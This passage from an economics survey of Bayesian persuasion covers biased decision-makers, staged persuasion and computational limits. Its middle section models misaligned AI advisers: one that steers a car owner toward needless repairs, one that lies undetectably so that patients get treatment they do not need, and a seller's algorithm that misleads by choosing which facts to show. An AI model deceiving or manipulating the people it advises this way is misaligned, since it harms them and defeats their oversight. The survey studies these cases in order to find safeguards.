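0.06 + 0.8ν ≥ 0.5, or ν ≥ 0.55.

Under the prosecutor's best rule, the correct posterior probability of guilt is now either 0 or 0.55. He implicates about 35% of innocent defendants and wins about 54.5% of cases (0.3/0.55). If the judge kept more than 5/7 of the weight on her prior, she would acquit even after conclusive proof of guilt.

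People can also make the opposite mistake of underweighting the prior, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. In a common model, the judge multiplies the strength of the evidence by a power of the prior odds. If she uses their square root, she treats odds of guilt of 3 to 7, or about 0.43, as about 0.65. The prosecutor can then implicate 65% of the innocent.

| Judge | Correct posterior at which she convicts | Convictions | Judge is right |
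|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| Keeps 20% of the weight on her prior | 0.55 | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| Uses the square root of the prior odds | 0.40 | 76% | 54% |

The judge who underreacts is right more often than the Bayesian because the prosecutor has to give her better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang similarly find that a customer biased against a product may end up better off than an unbiased one. The judge who neglects the prior convicts in more than 60% of cases, so she loses the protection of the limit that Bayes' rule set in the earlier sections.

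De Clippel and Zhang prove that none of the invertible distortions they study, including Bayes' rule, makes a decision-maker easier to persuade in every problem. An expert may prefer a biased decision-maker for one set of utility functions and a Bayesian for another.

Recommending actions may no longer be enough when decision-makers are biased. Suppose that the states A, B and C are equally likely. One message occurs only in A and C, with probability 1/2 in each, and another occurs only in B and C, also with probability 1/2 in each. After either message, the correct probability of C is 1/2. A decision-maker who overreacts by squaring the message's probability in each state also arrives at 1/2, because the message is equally likely in the two states where it can occur.

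If the expert merges the two messages into one recommendation, he sends it half the time in A, half the time in B and always in C. The correct probability of C is still 1/2, but the decision-maker puts it at 1/(1/4 + 1/4 + 1), or 2/3. If she acts only when she thinks the probability of C is at most 0.6, she would act after either original message but rejects the recommendation. De Clippel and Zhang show that recommendations suffice if the distortion turns straight lines of beliefs into straight lines. This is true of the judge who keeps 20% of the weight on her prior and of decision-makers with different priors. Otherwise, the expert may need as many messages as there are states.

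In *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, Tang and Ho (2021) also allow for random errors in the choice of action, which turn the step in the prosecutor's value function into a smooth slope.

### Persuading in stages

A Bayesian judge reaches the same belief whether she sees the evidence all at once or in stages, so the prosecutor gains nothing by spreading it out. He can gain if the judge keeps 20% of the weight on her prior. When the first test proves a defendant innocent, her belief in his guilt falls only to 0.06. If she treats 0.06 as her prior for the next test, a second test that always implicates the guilty and implicates 4% of the innocent will make her convict anyone it implicates. Using it on everyone the first test cleared raises the prosecutor's conviction rate from 54.5% to about 56.4%, and all the additional convictions are of people the first test had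 proved innocent.

Azrieli and Das (2026) analyse this strategy in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*. They assume that the decision-maker never rules out a state, and that repeating the same information eventually brings her to the correct belief. In problems with two actions, where the expert always prefers the non-default action, they show that the expert can gain from a sequence in every case exactly when the prior is always some weighted average of the biased beliefs that a disclosure rule can produce. With two states, this means that a disclosure rule can't move all her possible beliefs to the same side of the prior. Any decision-maker who keeps a fixed share of the weight on her prior meets the condition.

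They also show that this power has limits. In their example, the judge has a prior of 0.25 that a defendant is guilty and gives it half the weight when she updates, so the prosecutor wins at most 1/3 of cases with a single message. With any number of tests, her average belief that innocent defendants are guilty cannot rise above 0.25. Her belief can therefore reach the 0.5 needed to convict for at most half of them. Even if she convicts every guilty defendant, the prosecutor wins at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%, of cases. With a Bayesian judge who has the same prior, he would win at most 50%. The best sequence of tests is hard to find even in simple problems, so 62.5% is only an upper bound.

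In other problems, the expert can gain by repeating good news. Suppose a decision-maker's action equals her belief, the expert wants a high action, and the two states are equally likely. If she keeps half the weight on her current belief at each stage, a single message that reveals the state moves her belief to 1/4 or 3/4, and her action still averages 1/2. If the expert repeats the message only when the news is good, her belief ends at 1/4 or 7/8, and her average action rises to 0.5625.

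In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) shows that, under some regularity conditions, timing is irrelevant in every problem exactly when the updating rule is *divisible*, meaning that several messages lead to the same belief whether they arrive together or one at a time. Bayes' rule is divisible. So is a rule that exaggerates or understates the strength of evidence by raising its likelihood to a fixed power, but treats the prior correctly.

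Base-rate neglect is not divisible, and the prosecutor can exploit it with a report that contains no information. A judge who takes the square root of the prior odds does so again at each stage, so an empty report raises her belief in guilt from 0.3 to about 0.4. The prosecutor can then win a conviction in about 87% of cases with a single test, compared with 76% without the empty report. Kobayashi proves that in the prosecutor's problem, a judge who gives the prior too little weight is always more vulnerable to evidence presented in stages than all at once, while one who gives it too much weight is not.

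These judges interpret each new test in light of what they already know. According to Azrieli and Das, Levy and colleagues instead studied decision-makers who treat related pieces of evidence as independent, and found that an expert who sends many such pieces can produce almost any desired belief in each state.

### Learning an unknown bias

The prosecutor needs to know how strongly the judge underreacts to evidence. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) study an expert who sees how the same decision-maker acts over T rounds. The decision-maker keeps the same share of the weight on her prior in every round, but the expert doesn't know how large that share is.

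As with an unknown prior, the expert could halve the range of possible biases with each test, which would make total regret grow like log T. But aiming too low hurts the expert far more than aiming too high. If the judge convicts once the correct posterior reaches 0.55, the prosecutor's success rate falls from 54.5% to 53.6% if he aims for 0.56, but to zero if he aims for 0.54.

In Pan and colleagues' method, the expert therefore starts with evidence strong enough for any bias still in the range and weakens it step by step until the decision-maker stops responding. The expert then returns to the last level that worked and repeats the search with the square of the previous step size, giving steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Later phases may involve more tests, but each successful test sacrifices less of the expert's payoff, and each phase has at most one failure. For a million rounds,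 six phases are enough, whereas repeated halving would take 20 steps.

With this method, total regret grows only like log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. The result covers any finite number of states and actions, whereas Li and Lin's expert achieved log log T only when there were two actions. One likely reason for the difference is that this bias is a single number, while a prior has a separate probability for each state. The guarantee depends on the bias staying the same and having this form.

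### Computing the rule

Even an expert who knows the prior and both utility functions may be unable to compute the best rule. If the state consists of n yes-or-no facts, each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2ⁿ states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and 30 give more than a billion. With 30 facts and two actions, the linear program has over two billion unknowns. (Whether anyone could even list the states for an AI adviser is a question for a later section.)

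A long list of states may still have a short description. If ten stocks are independent, for example, the expert can describe the prior by listing each stock's possible returns and their probabilities. Dughmi and Xu ask when an algorithm can work from such a description in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time.

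If the stocks' returns are independent and have the same distribution, the expert can find the best rule in polynomial time. The stocks are interchangeable, so the algorithm doesn't have to treat each combination of returns separately. Dughmi and Xu compare recommending a stock to awarding a single item in an auction where the stocks are the bidders, and use a known theorem about which probabilities of winning are possible in an auction. They also give a simpler method that sends a separate message about each stock and guarantees the expert at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best payoff.

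If the stocks are independent but have different distributions, computing the expert's best payoff exactly is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp-P hard"). The class #P consists of problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle when any proposed solution is easy to check, such as counting the ways to seat wedding guests so that no one sits next to an enemy. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, since counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

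This result is about computing the exact payoff in the hardest cases, so an expert may still do well in typical ones. Dughmi and Xu also leave open whether an algorithm could choose the right message for each state as it arises, without computing the whole rule or its payoff.

Uncertainty about the decision-maker can also make the computation harder. An expert could assign probabilities to the possible priors and maximize its average payoff, instead of planning for the worst prior. Li and Lin cite a proof that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of search problems that no one knows how to solve quickly.

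The expert can approximate the best scheme even when the payoffs of different actions are related in complicated ways. In Dughmi and Xu's last method, the expert needs only a way to draw random states from the prior. The expert draws a sample of states and solves the linear program for that sample alone. For any small ε, the expert's payoff is within ε of the best possible, and the decision-maker loses at most ε by following a recommendation instead of taking her best alternative. The running time depends on the number of actions and on 1/ε, but not on the number of states.

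The second ε may matter more than the first, because a judge who loses even a little by convicting has no reason to convict. If the approximate rule leaves her belief in guilt at 0.49, following the recommendation lowers her expected payoff by only 0.02, but a strictly rational judge will acquit everyone. The prosecutor in the two-state problem could fix this by implicating slightly fewer innocent defendants. Dughmi and Xu prove that no such repair works in general when the expert can only sample from the prior. In that setting, any polynomial-time method that comes close to the best payoff must sometimes recommend actions that the decision-maker would do better to refuse.

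## Theory: what a misaligned AI adviser would reveal

The prosecutor knows one fact and wants one decision, but an AI adviser may answer dozens of questions for the same person. Its designers may also have failed to give it that person's goals. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) work out how much such an adviser could help a decision-maker in a simple case. The state is a string of n bits. The decision-maker guesses every bit and wants as many correct guesses as possible. The AI sees the whole string and wants as many guesses of 1 as possible, whether or not they are correct. Everything else is as in the standard model.

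For example, suppose a garage uses an AI to check cars for n possible faults. The car's owner wants to repair exactly what is broken, while the AI's objective is to get her to order as many repairs as possible.

### How much the decision-maker can gain

Suppose there are two possible faults, which are independent and each present with probability 0.3. Without advice, the owner orders no repairs and is right about 1.4 of the two faults on average. The AI does best by applying the prosecutor's rule to each fault separately. The owner then orders each repair 60% of the time and is right about each fault 70% of the time. On average, the AI gets 1.2 repairs, and the owner is still right about 1.4 of the two faults.

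To find out whether she can ever do better, Yachbes and Tardos start with a single bit. Give one point for a correct guess and one point for a guess of 1. If the bit is 0, the total is one point whichever way she guesses. If the bit is 1, the total is two points for a guess of 1 and none for a guess of 0. The total is therefore never more than 1 plus the value of the bit. Adding up over all the bits and taking averages gives the trade-off

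R + S ≤ n + P,

where R is her expected number of correct guesses, S is the expected number of guesses of 1, and P is the expected number of 1s in the string. For the car, the right-hand side is 2.6, which is exactly 1.4 + 1.2.

There is also a limit on S. If a bit is 1 with probability p below one half, she guesses 1 at most 2p of the time, because the obedience constraint requires at least half of those guesses to be right. If p is one half or more, she may guess 1 every time. Call the sum of these limits M. Her score from the prior alone, R₀, turns out to equal n + P − M, so the trade-off becomes

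R ≤ R₀ + (M − S).

She can gain at most the amount by which the AI falls short of its limit. When the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can always reach the limit by treating each bit separately, as it did with the two faults.

Correlation between the bits can force the AI to give up some guesses of 1, because a message that makes the person guessing unsure about one bit may settle another. Yachbes and Tardos compare the n guesses to n people who all see the same public message.

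A simple rule shows that it never has to give up too many. The AI draws a second string at random from the prior and names both strings, the true one and the random one, without saying which is which. She finds them equally likely. Wherever at least one of them has a 1, the probability of a 1 is at least one half, and she guesses 1 (she breaks ties in the AI's favour, as usual). A bit that is 1 with probability p therefore gets a guess of 1 with probability

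1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

This is at least halfway between p, which the AI would get by revealing everything, and the limit for that bit. The AI's best rule does at least as well, so it falls short of M by at most half of M − P. And M − P is the number of mistakes she would expect to make on her own, n − R₀. At most, then, the AI's advice removes half of her mistakes:

R ≤ R₀ + (n − R₀)/2.

Since she can get at least half the bits right without help, this is never more than 3/2 of R₀.

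| Rule for the two faults | Repairs ordered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0 | 1.4 |
| Reveal everything | 0.6 | 2 |
| Name the true state beside a random one | 1.02 | 1.58 |
| The AI's best rule | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Weak correlation helps her only slightly. Suppose every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent, with the same probability for each bit. Then the AI's advice adds at most ηn correct guesses, which is at most one guess for 20 bits and η = 0.05.

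Yachbes and Tardos leave open whether she can ever gain the full 50%. Their best example has six bits and only six possible strings. The third bit is 1 with probability 0.4, and each of the others is 1 with probability 0.5. From the prior alone, she gets 3.1 bits right on average. Under one of the AI's best rules, every message leaves her with two equally likely strings, such as 001000 and 010111, for which she guesses 011111. On average, the AI gets her to guess 1 on five bits, and she gets 3.9 bits right, about 26% more than from the prior alone.

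This gain depends on the AI's goodwill. The AI could also get its five guesses of 1 by revealing nothing, because she would be indifferent about five of the bits and would guess 1 for each. Her score would then be back at 3.1. Yachbes and Tardos use the highest score she can get under any rule that is best for the AI, so their figure assumes an AI that helps her when doing so doesn't reduce the number of 1s she guesses.

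The factor of 3/2 caps her gain but does not limit her loss. Information never makes a Bayesian worse off on average, but this protects her only if she knows the rule. If the garage's AI reported both faults in every car and the owner believed it, she would be right about 0.6 faults on average instead of 1.4.

### Several advisers with different goals

A decision-maker with only one adviser cannot find out what it withholds. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a second or third adviser would reveal it, even if all of them are misaligned. Each adviser commits to a rule for conducting a conversation, and the decision-maker, knowing all the rules, questions the advisers and then acts. The advisers all have the same information, and each cares about what she does. She may also have information of her own.

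The main assumption is that some weighted average of the advisers' utility functions comes close to hers. (Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the *convex hull*.) In symbols, there are nonnegative weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state ω. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Every AI prefers better treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies have an AI on the market, these biases cancel out in the average, and what remains is the doctor's own goal.

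A courtroom example shows why this helps. Suppose the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a just verdict and 1 for an unjust one. If the judge convicts, the prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge and the defence lawyer gets 0. If the judge acquits, the lawyers' payoffs are reversed. The two lawyers' payoffs therefore always add up to the judge's.

Either lawyer could reveal the truth alone. The prosecutor would then get 4/3 on average and the defence lawyer 2/3. In equilibrium neither can gain by changing what they reveal, so each must already be getting at least this much. The judge's payoff is the sum of theirs, so it is at least 2, which is the most she can get. She therefore makes the right decision every time, even though neither lawyer wants her to know everything.

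Collina and colleagues apply the same addition to the general case. If a single aligned adviser could lead the decision-maker to her best action, then her utility in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what she would get with that adviser. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

The guarantee fails if the advisers ignore each other. Suppose each lawyer in the example chooses the rule that would be best if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge's prior of 2/3 that the defendant is guilty is already enough for her to convict. The defence lawyer's rule sends the message "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. After that message, the judge believes the probability of guilt is exactly one half, and she acquits. Her average payoff is 5/3, the same as with no advice. This is not an equilibrium, because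 the prosecutor could double his payoff by revealing the truth, but to see this he has to take the defence lawyer's rule into account.

It also fails if all the advisers lean the same way. If the advisers are two of the original prosecutors, who want a conviction whatever the truth, one can follow the 60% rule while the other stays silent. Neither has a reason to change, since no rule would produce more convictions. No weighted average of their utility functions resembles the judge's.

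If the advisers' errors are random, a large enough group of advisers will satisfy the condition. Collina and colleagues assume that each adviser's utility function equals the decision-maker's plus independent noise that averages to zero. By their formula, with ten actions and ten states, 415 advisers are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Consulting more advisers would not remove an error that they all share.

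They also tested whether weighted averages come closer to a person's views than single models do. In one test, the language model gpt-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the person, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for the advisers. The best weighted average had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single rewording. For film ratings by real viewers, the reduction was about 71%, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single model. These results support the idea behind the condition more than the condition itself, because the tests measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error over all actions and states.

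In a second version of the model, the decision-maker evaluates all the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best. An adviser she would otherwise reject can get her to choose it by behaving as an aligned one would. By the same reasoning as before, she gets within 2ε of what an aligned adviser would give her, but this time the guarantee holds even if such an adviser couldn't lead her to her best action. Collina and colleagues computed equilibria of this game for small cases with up to six advisers. Her payoff never fell below the guarantee, and in most cases much of the improvement came from adding a second adviser.

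### When competition reveals more

Economists' results on competing experts, which predate the idea's application to AI, are more mixed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can either increase or reduce what the decision-maker learns. They also find the exact condition under which competing experts, whatever they want, never leave her less informed than colluding experts would. Each expert must be able, acting alone, to bring about any outcome in which the decision-maker knows more, as *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains.

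This condition concerns which rules the experts can choose, while Collina and colleagues' condition concerns what the experts want. For example, if each of the two prosecutors can add any evidence to what the other presents, they meet Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition, so competition reveals at least as much as collusion would. But colluding prosecutors would use the 60% rule, from which the judge gains nothing.

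Even experts with exactly opposed interests may not reveal everything. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) find that full disclosure by all of them is always an equilibrium. They need a further condition to rule out other equilibria, and Collina and colleagues point out that this condition cannot hold when there are more states than actions. In some other communication games, additional experts can harm the decision-maker, according to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*.

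Uncertainty about the experts' goals can help the decision-maker. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) study a decision-maker who hears only one expert of her choice. They show that two experts are enough for full disclosure if neither is sure of the other's goals and each might be perfectly aligned with her. The weighted-average condition requires neither assumption. In a laboratory experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two opposed experts revealed more than one did, but not everything.

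All these guarantees describe equilibria, and real advisers might never reach one. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that computing an expert's best reply to the others' rules is NP-hard. Finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to look for local equilibria, in which no expert gains from a small change to its rule. Some of the equilibria they found were better for some players than full disclosure and worse for none.

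This difficulty affects the argument in Collina and colleagues less than it may seem. The argument needs only that no adviser would gain by switching to the rule an aligned adviser would use, not that each adviser has found its best reply. An adviser that would gain from the switch could make it, and the decision-maker would then have what she needs.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that the advisers all know the same things. If one AI has read the patient's scans and another her blood tests, neither can reveal the whole truth alone, and the outcome may depend on which of them switches. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies experts who each see a different part of the state. Collina and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker can work out the right beliefs from everything she hears. In their view, later work should relax both this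 assumption and the assumption that advisers commit to fixed rules.

### An AI that may be lying

In the models so far, the AI could withhold information but not misstate it. In *Friend or Foe* by Fudenberg and Liang (2025), it can lie, and the decision-maker doesn't know whether it shares her goals or opposes them. Her only defence is to choose what information the AI sees.

Suppose she knows from past data that 40% of patients need a certain treatment. She gains 1 by treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 by treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. She can show the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, but she doesn't know how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI does know, and it reports what share of each group needs treatment. She then treats any group whose reported share is at least one half.

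In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, an aligned AI tells her so, and her average payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits her data and she cannot detect the lie. She treats 60% of the patients, none of whom need it, and her average payoff is −0.6.

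She can limit the damage by letting the AI single out fewer people. If the attribute separates just under 20% of patients from the rest, the AI can persuade her to treat that group but not the others. To get the others treated, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which would be more than 40% of all patients.

| Share of patients the AI can single out | Payoff in the best case | Payoff in the worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
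|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |

The last column assumes that an aligned AI is always paired with the best case and a misaligned one with the worst. Fudenberg and Liang show that there is no middle option when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need the treatment. In those situations, she should give the AI everything it could use if she thinks it is more likely to be aligned than misaligned, and nothing otherwise.

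An extension of the model lets the decision-maker also limit how much the attribute could reveal. If at most a third of patients need treatment and she is moderately wary, she should pick attributes that could prove someone needs treatment but could never prove someone doesn't.

This model keeps one part of Bayesian persuasion. The AI's report must average out to the known rate of 40%, much as Bayes-plausible posteriors must average to the prior. The model drops commitment, truthful messages and the assumption that the decision-maker knows the AI's utility function. Because she acts on any report that fits her data, a misaligned AI can leave her worse off than having no AI, a harm she is protected from in Bayesian persuasion. The roles also change, with the decision-maker now designing the information and the AI receiving it.

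### An algorithm that chooses which facts to show

Even an adviser that states only facts can mislead by its choice of facts. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that sees everything about a case, such as a job application, and shows a person at most k features of it. The algorithm commits to a rule for choosing the features and cannot alter them. Both assumptions are standard. Guo and Spiess drop the usual conflict of interest by giving the algorithm the same goal as the person, and they allow only lists of features as messages. The person can be *sophisticated*, knowing the rule and asking why the algorithm chose these features, or *naive*, considering only the features themselves.

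A disclosure rule that works for a sophisticated reader can fail badly for a naive one. Suppose a case has two features. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may show one feature, and the reader must estimate both. If the algorithm shows the first feature when the sum is odd and the second when it is even, a sophisticated reader can always work out the missing feature. A naive reader assumes the missing feature is at its average, so her squared error averages 10.25. It would be only 0.25 if the algorithm always showed her the second feature.

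The best rule for a sophisticated reader is also NP-hard to compute, even when the algorithm shows a single yes-or-no feature. For a naive reader, the algorithm can take each case separately and try every small set of features, so Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader.

In one simulation, a naive reader estimated the price and other characteristics of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. On a scale where her error is 1 with no information, seeing the same ten well-chosen features of every home reduced it to 0.39. When an algorithm chose ten features separately for each home, her error fell to 0.16. Seeing all 43 features other than the price gave an error of 0.24, which was worse than seeing the ten chosen for each home. The algorithm had access to the price and picked features that brought her estimate close to the truth, and the remaining features could move it away again.

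A misaligned algorithm could use the same power against her. Guo and Spiess note that it could deceive by leaving out the most relevant features, though it could not misstate any. Suppose a house has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth 1 for every good one. The seller's algorithm shows the buyer one feature, choosing a good one if there is one. A naive buyer values the house at 1.5 after seeing a good feature and at 0.5 after seeing a bad one. She sees a good feature three times in four, so her valuations average 1.25, although the houses are worth 1 on average. A buyer who knew the rule would value the house at 4/3 after a good feature and at 0 after a bad one, which averages to 1.

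## Laboratory experiments with people

The theory assumes that the expert finds the best disclosure rule and that the decision-maker responds to it correctly. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying students to play versions of the prosecutor's game. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, explains that these assumptions are hard to test with data from ordinary life because researchers can rarely observe what an expert knows, which rules the expert could have chosen, or what the two parties want.

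In a laboratory, the experimenter gives the subjects the list of states, the prior and the payoffs, and a computer carries out the expert's rule and shows it to the decision-maker. Such experiments can show how well people reason under these conditions, but not whether a real expert would know the prior or whether a real decision-maker would ever see the rule.

### Cards in envelopes

In Nguyen's experiment, the expert has two red cards and three blue ones, and puts each card into a red or a blue envelope. A computer then picks one of the five envelopes at random. The decision-maker, who sees how the expert filled the envelopes and the colour of the one picked, guesses the colour of the card inside. She earns a point if she is right, and the expert earns a point if the guess is red. The card's colour is the state and the envelope's colour is the message, so the expert chooses a disclosure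 rule by sorting cards, without having to think about probabilities.

By the prosecutor's reasoning, the expert should put both red cards and two of the blue ones into red envelopes. The computer then picks a red envelope 80% of the time, and the card inside is equally likely to be red or blue. This strategy works only if the decision-maker guesses red when she is indifferent. *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory”* (Lu, 2017) reports that decision-makers in the experiment did so about 60% of the time. At that rate, the expert would earn 0.48 points per round.

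The expert does better by putting only one blue card with the red ones. A red envelope then holds a red card two times in three, and the expert earns 0.6 if the decision-maker always guesses red when she sees a red envelope. Nguyen counts this as the best rule. The prosecutor could guard against unfavourable ties by giving up less than one percentage point, but the smallest safety margin available to an expert with five cards is a whole card.

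In pilot sessions of 16 paid rounds, experts could arrange the cards as they liked, and Nguyen found that their choices looked random. Lu puts the share of best choices at about a third, with little improvement over time. In the main experiment, with 84 students, Nguyen offered only four arrangements, extended play to 80 paid rounds and showed experts the average payoff each arrangement had earned so far. The share of experts choosing the best arrangement rose to about 70% by the last round. Decision-makers guessed as the theory predicts in 91% of rounds.

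The 70% is an average over experts who behaved quite differently. Lu reports that about half of them settled on the best rule, a quarter settled on a worse one and a quarter never settled. Lu also asks whether some experts gave up on the best rule because unlucky early results had made its displayed average misleadingly low.

Nguyen changed the menu, the feedback and the number of rounds together, so we can't tell from a comparison with the pilot which change helped most. Choosing from four rules with their past earnings on display is also much easier than finding the best of all possible rules, as the expert in the model must do.

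### A game with adjustable commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, let experts choose any rule and varied how firmly it bound them. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The decision-maker earns $2 if she guesses the colour, and the expert earns $2 if she guesses red. This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of 1/3 instead of 0.3. The possible messages are "red", "blue" and a blank, and each round has three stages:

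1. *Commitment.* Before learning the colour, the expert uses sliders to set the probability of each message for each colour. The decision-maker will see these settings.
2. *Revision.* The expert learns the colour of the ball and may secretly change the probabilities for that colour.
3. *Guessing.* The computer draws the message from the announced rule with probability χ, and from the revised one otherwise. The decision-maker doesn't know which of the two it used. She says what she would guess after each possible message.

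The set-up matches the weak institution discussed earlier, which carries out the expert's official rule only with probability χ. Fréchette and colleagues set χ to 20%, 80% or 100%, and left out the revision stage at 100%. At each level, one group of experts could send any message for any ball, while the software limited another group to telling the truth or sending a blank. This made six versions of the game. The researchers recruited 384 students at New York University, and each played one version for 25 paid rounds, in a fixed role as expert or decision-maker, with randomly chosen partners. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, after the players had had time to learn the game.

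In theory, commitment lets experts in the group that can lie reveal more, and lets those in the group that cannot lie hold information back. This is because, as in the prosecutor's case, an expert who is hardly bound conveys nothing if it can lie and everything if it cannot. With full commitment, an expert who cannot lie does best by sending a blank for the red ball and for half of the blue ones, and "blue" for the rest. After a blank, the decision-maker believes red and blue are equally likely.

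An expert who can lie gets the same result by sending "red" for the red ball and for half of the blue ones. So with full commitment, it should make no difference whether the expert can lie.

At χ = 80%, an expert who can lie should announce that they will call only 3/8 of the blue balls red. This makes up for their own later interference, just as the prosecutor made up for the unreliable laboratory.

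An expert who cannot lie will show the red ball whenever they can revise, which makes a blank less convincing. To compensate, the expert should announce blanks for only a quarter of the blue balls instead of half.

### How much the experts revealed

Fréchette and colleagues measure informativeness by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make after seeing the expert's messages. The correlation is 1 if the messages always reveal the colour and 0 if they never lead to a useful change of guess. They use a hypothetical Bayesian so that real decision-makers' mistakes don't affect the measure. Under the expert's best rule with full commitment, the Bayesian always guesses red when the ball is red and guesses red half the time when it is blue, which gives a correlation of 0.50.

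| | χ = 20% | χ = 80% | χ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert cannot lie: predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Expert cannot lie: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Expert can lie: predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expert can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

These averages come from Fréchette and colleagues' December 2021 manuscript. Their 2019 working paper has the same values except at 80%, where each differs by 0.01.

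As predicted, commitment reduced what experts revealed when they could not lie and increased it when they could. The same experts also changed their behaviour between the two stages. At χ = 80%, the average informativeness of the rules fell from 0.43 when announced to 0.02 after revision among experts who could lie, and rose from 0.83 to 0.99 among those who could not.

The theory predicted the sizes of the effects less well. When experts could not lie, informativeness should have fallen by 0.50 between the lowest and highest levels of commitment, but it fell by 0.13. With full commitment, the two groups should have revealed the same amount, but informativeness was 0.77 for experts who could not lie and 0.34 for those who could.

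Whether the experts who could lie revealed too little depends on the measure. Fréchette and colleagues also compare the average posterior for red when the ball is red with the average when it is blue. Under the best rule, the difference is 0.25. It was 0.30 for experts who could lie and 0.69 for those who could not. By this measure, the experts who could lie still revealed less than the others, but slightly more than predicted.

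The two measures can disagree because each averages over experts who behave differently. If 30% of experts revealed everything and 70% revealed nothing, both measures would equal 0.30. That is below the best rule's score on the first measure and above it on the second, although none of them would be using the best rule.

### Commitment blindness

To see what individual experts were doing, Fréchette and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the experts' choices in both stages of the games with χ = 80% into four groups.

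| Behaviour | Expert can lie | Expert cannot lie |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the prediction in both stages | 46% | 23% |
| Acts in both stages as if nothing were binding | 30% | 33% |
| Seems reluctant to lie or mislead | 9% | 22% |
| Responds to commitment but conceals too little | – | 22% |
| No clear pattern | 15% | – |

The percentages are shares of choices, but a typical expert stayed in the same group more than 80% of the time.

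Fréchette and colleagues call the behaviour in the second row *commitment blindness*. When these experts can lie, they announce that they will say "red" whatever the ball's colour, and they do the same when they revise. Their messages therefore convey almost nothing (informativeness 0.01). When they cannot lie, they announce that they will show every red ball and send a blank for every blue one, which reveals nearly everything (informativeness 0.94). In both games, their choices would make sense if their announcements were not binding. The same mistake therefore lowers informativeness when experts can lie and raises it when they cannot, which is the pattern that needs explaining.

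Neither a dislike of lying nor generosity would produce this pattern. Experts who disliked lying would have revealed more than these experts did when lying was possible. Generous experts would not always say "red", because doing so earns them as little as the game allows, and a more informative rule would pay both players more.

The clustering can identify commitment blindness only in games with a revision stage, so we have to infer that the same behaviour causes the gap at full commitment. Fréchette and colleagues also don't know why people behave this way. Some may not understand what it means to be bound by an announcement, and others may misjudge how decision-makers will react. Experts may also copy into the first stage what they plan to do in the revision stage, although that can't explain a gap in games without a revision stage. Setting a probability for every message and both colours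 is also harder than choosing a message for a ball one has already seen.

Fréchette and colleagues also simulated the games with full commitment, assuming that players make random errors but make an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff. The simulation reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap in informativeness. This supports the claim that these kinds of expert, plus random errors, are enough to produce most of the gap. But the simulation takes the four typical rules in each game from the experts' actual choices, so it doesn't explain why people choose those rules.

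### How the decision-makers responded

The decision-makers understood that an announced rule means less when the expert can usually break it. With full commitment, they guessed red after the message "red" 40 percentage points more often when the rule, taken at face value, implied that the ball was probably red than when it implied that the ball was probably blue. When the expert could usually break the rule (χ = 20%), the difference was only 6 points.

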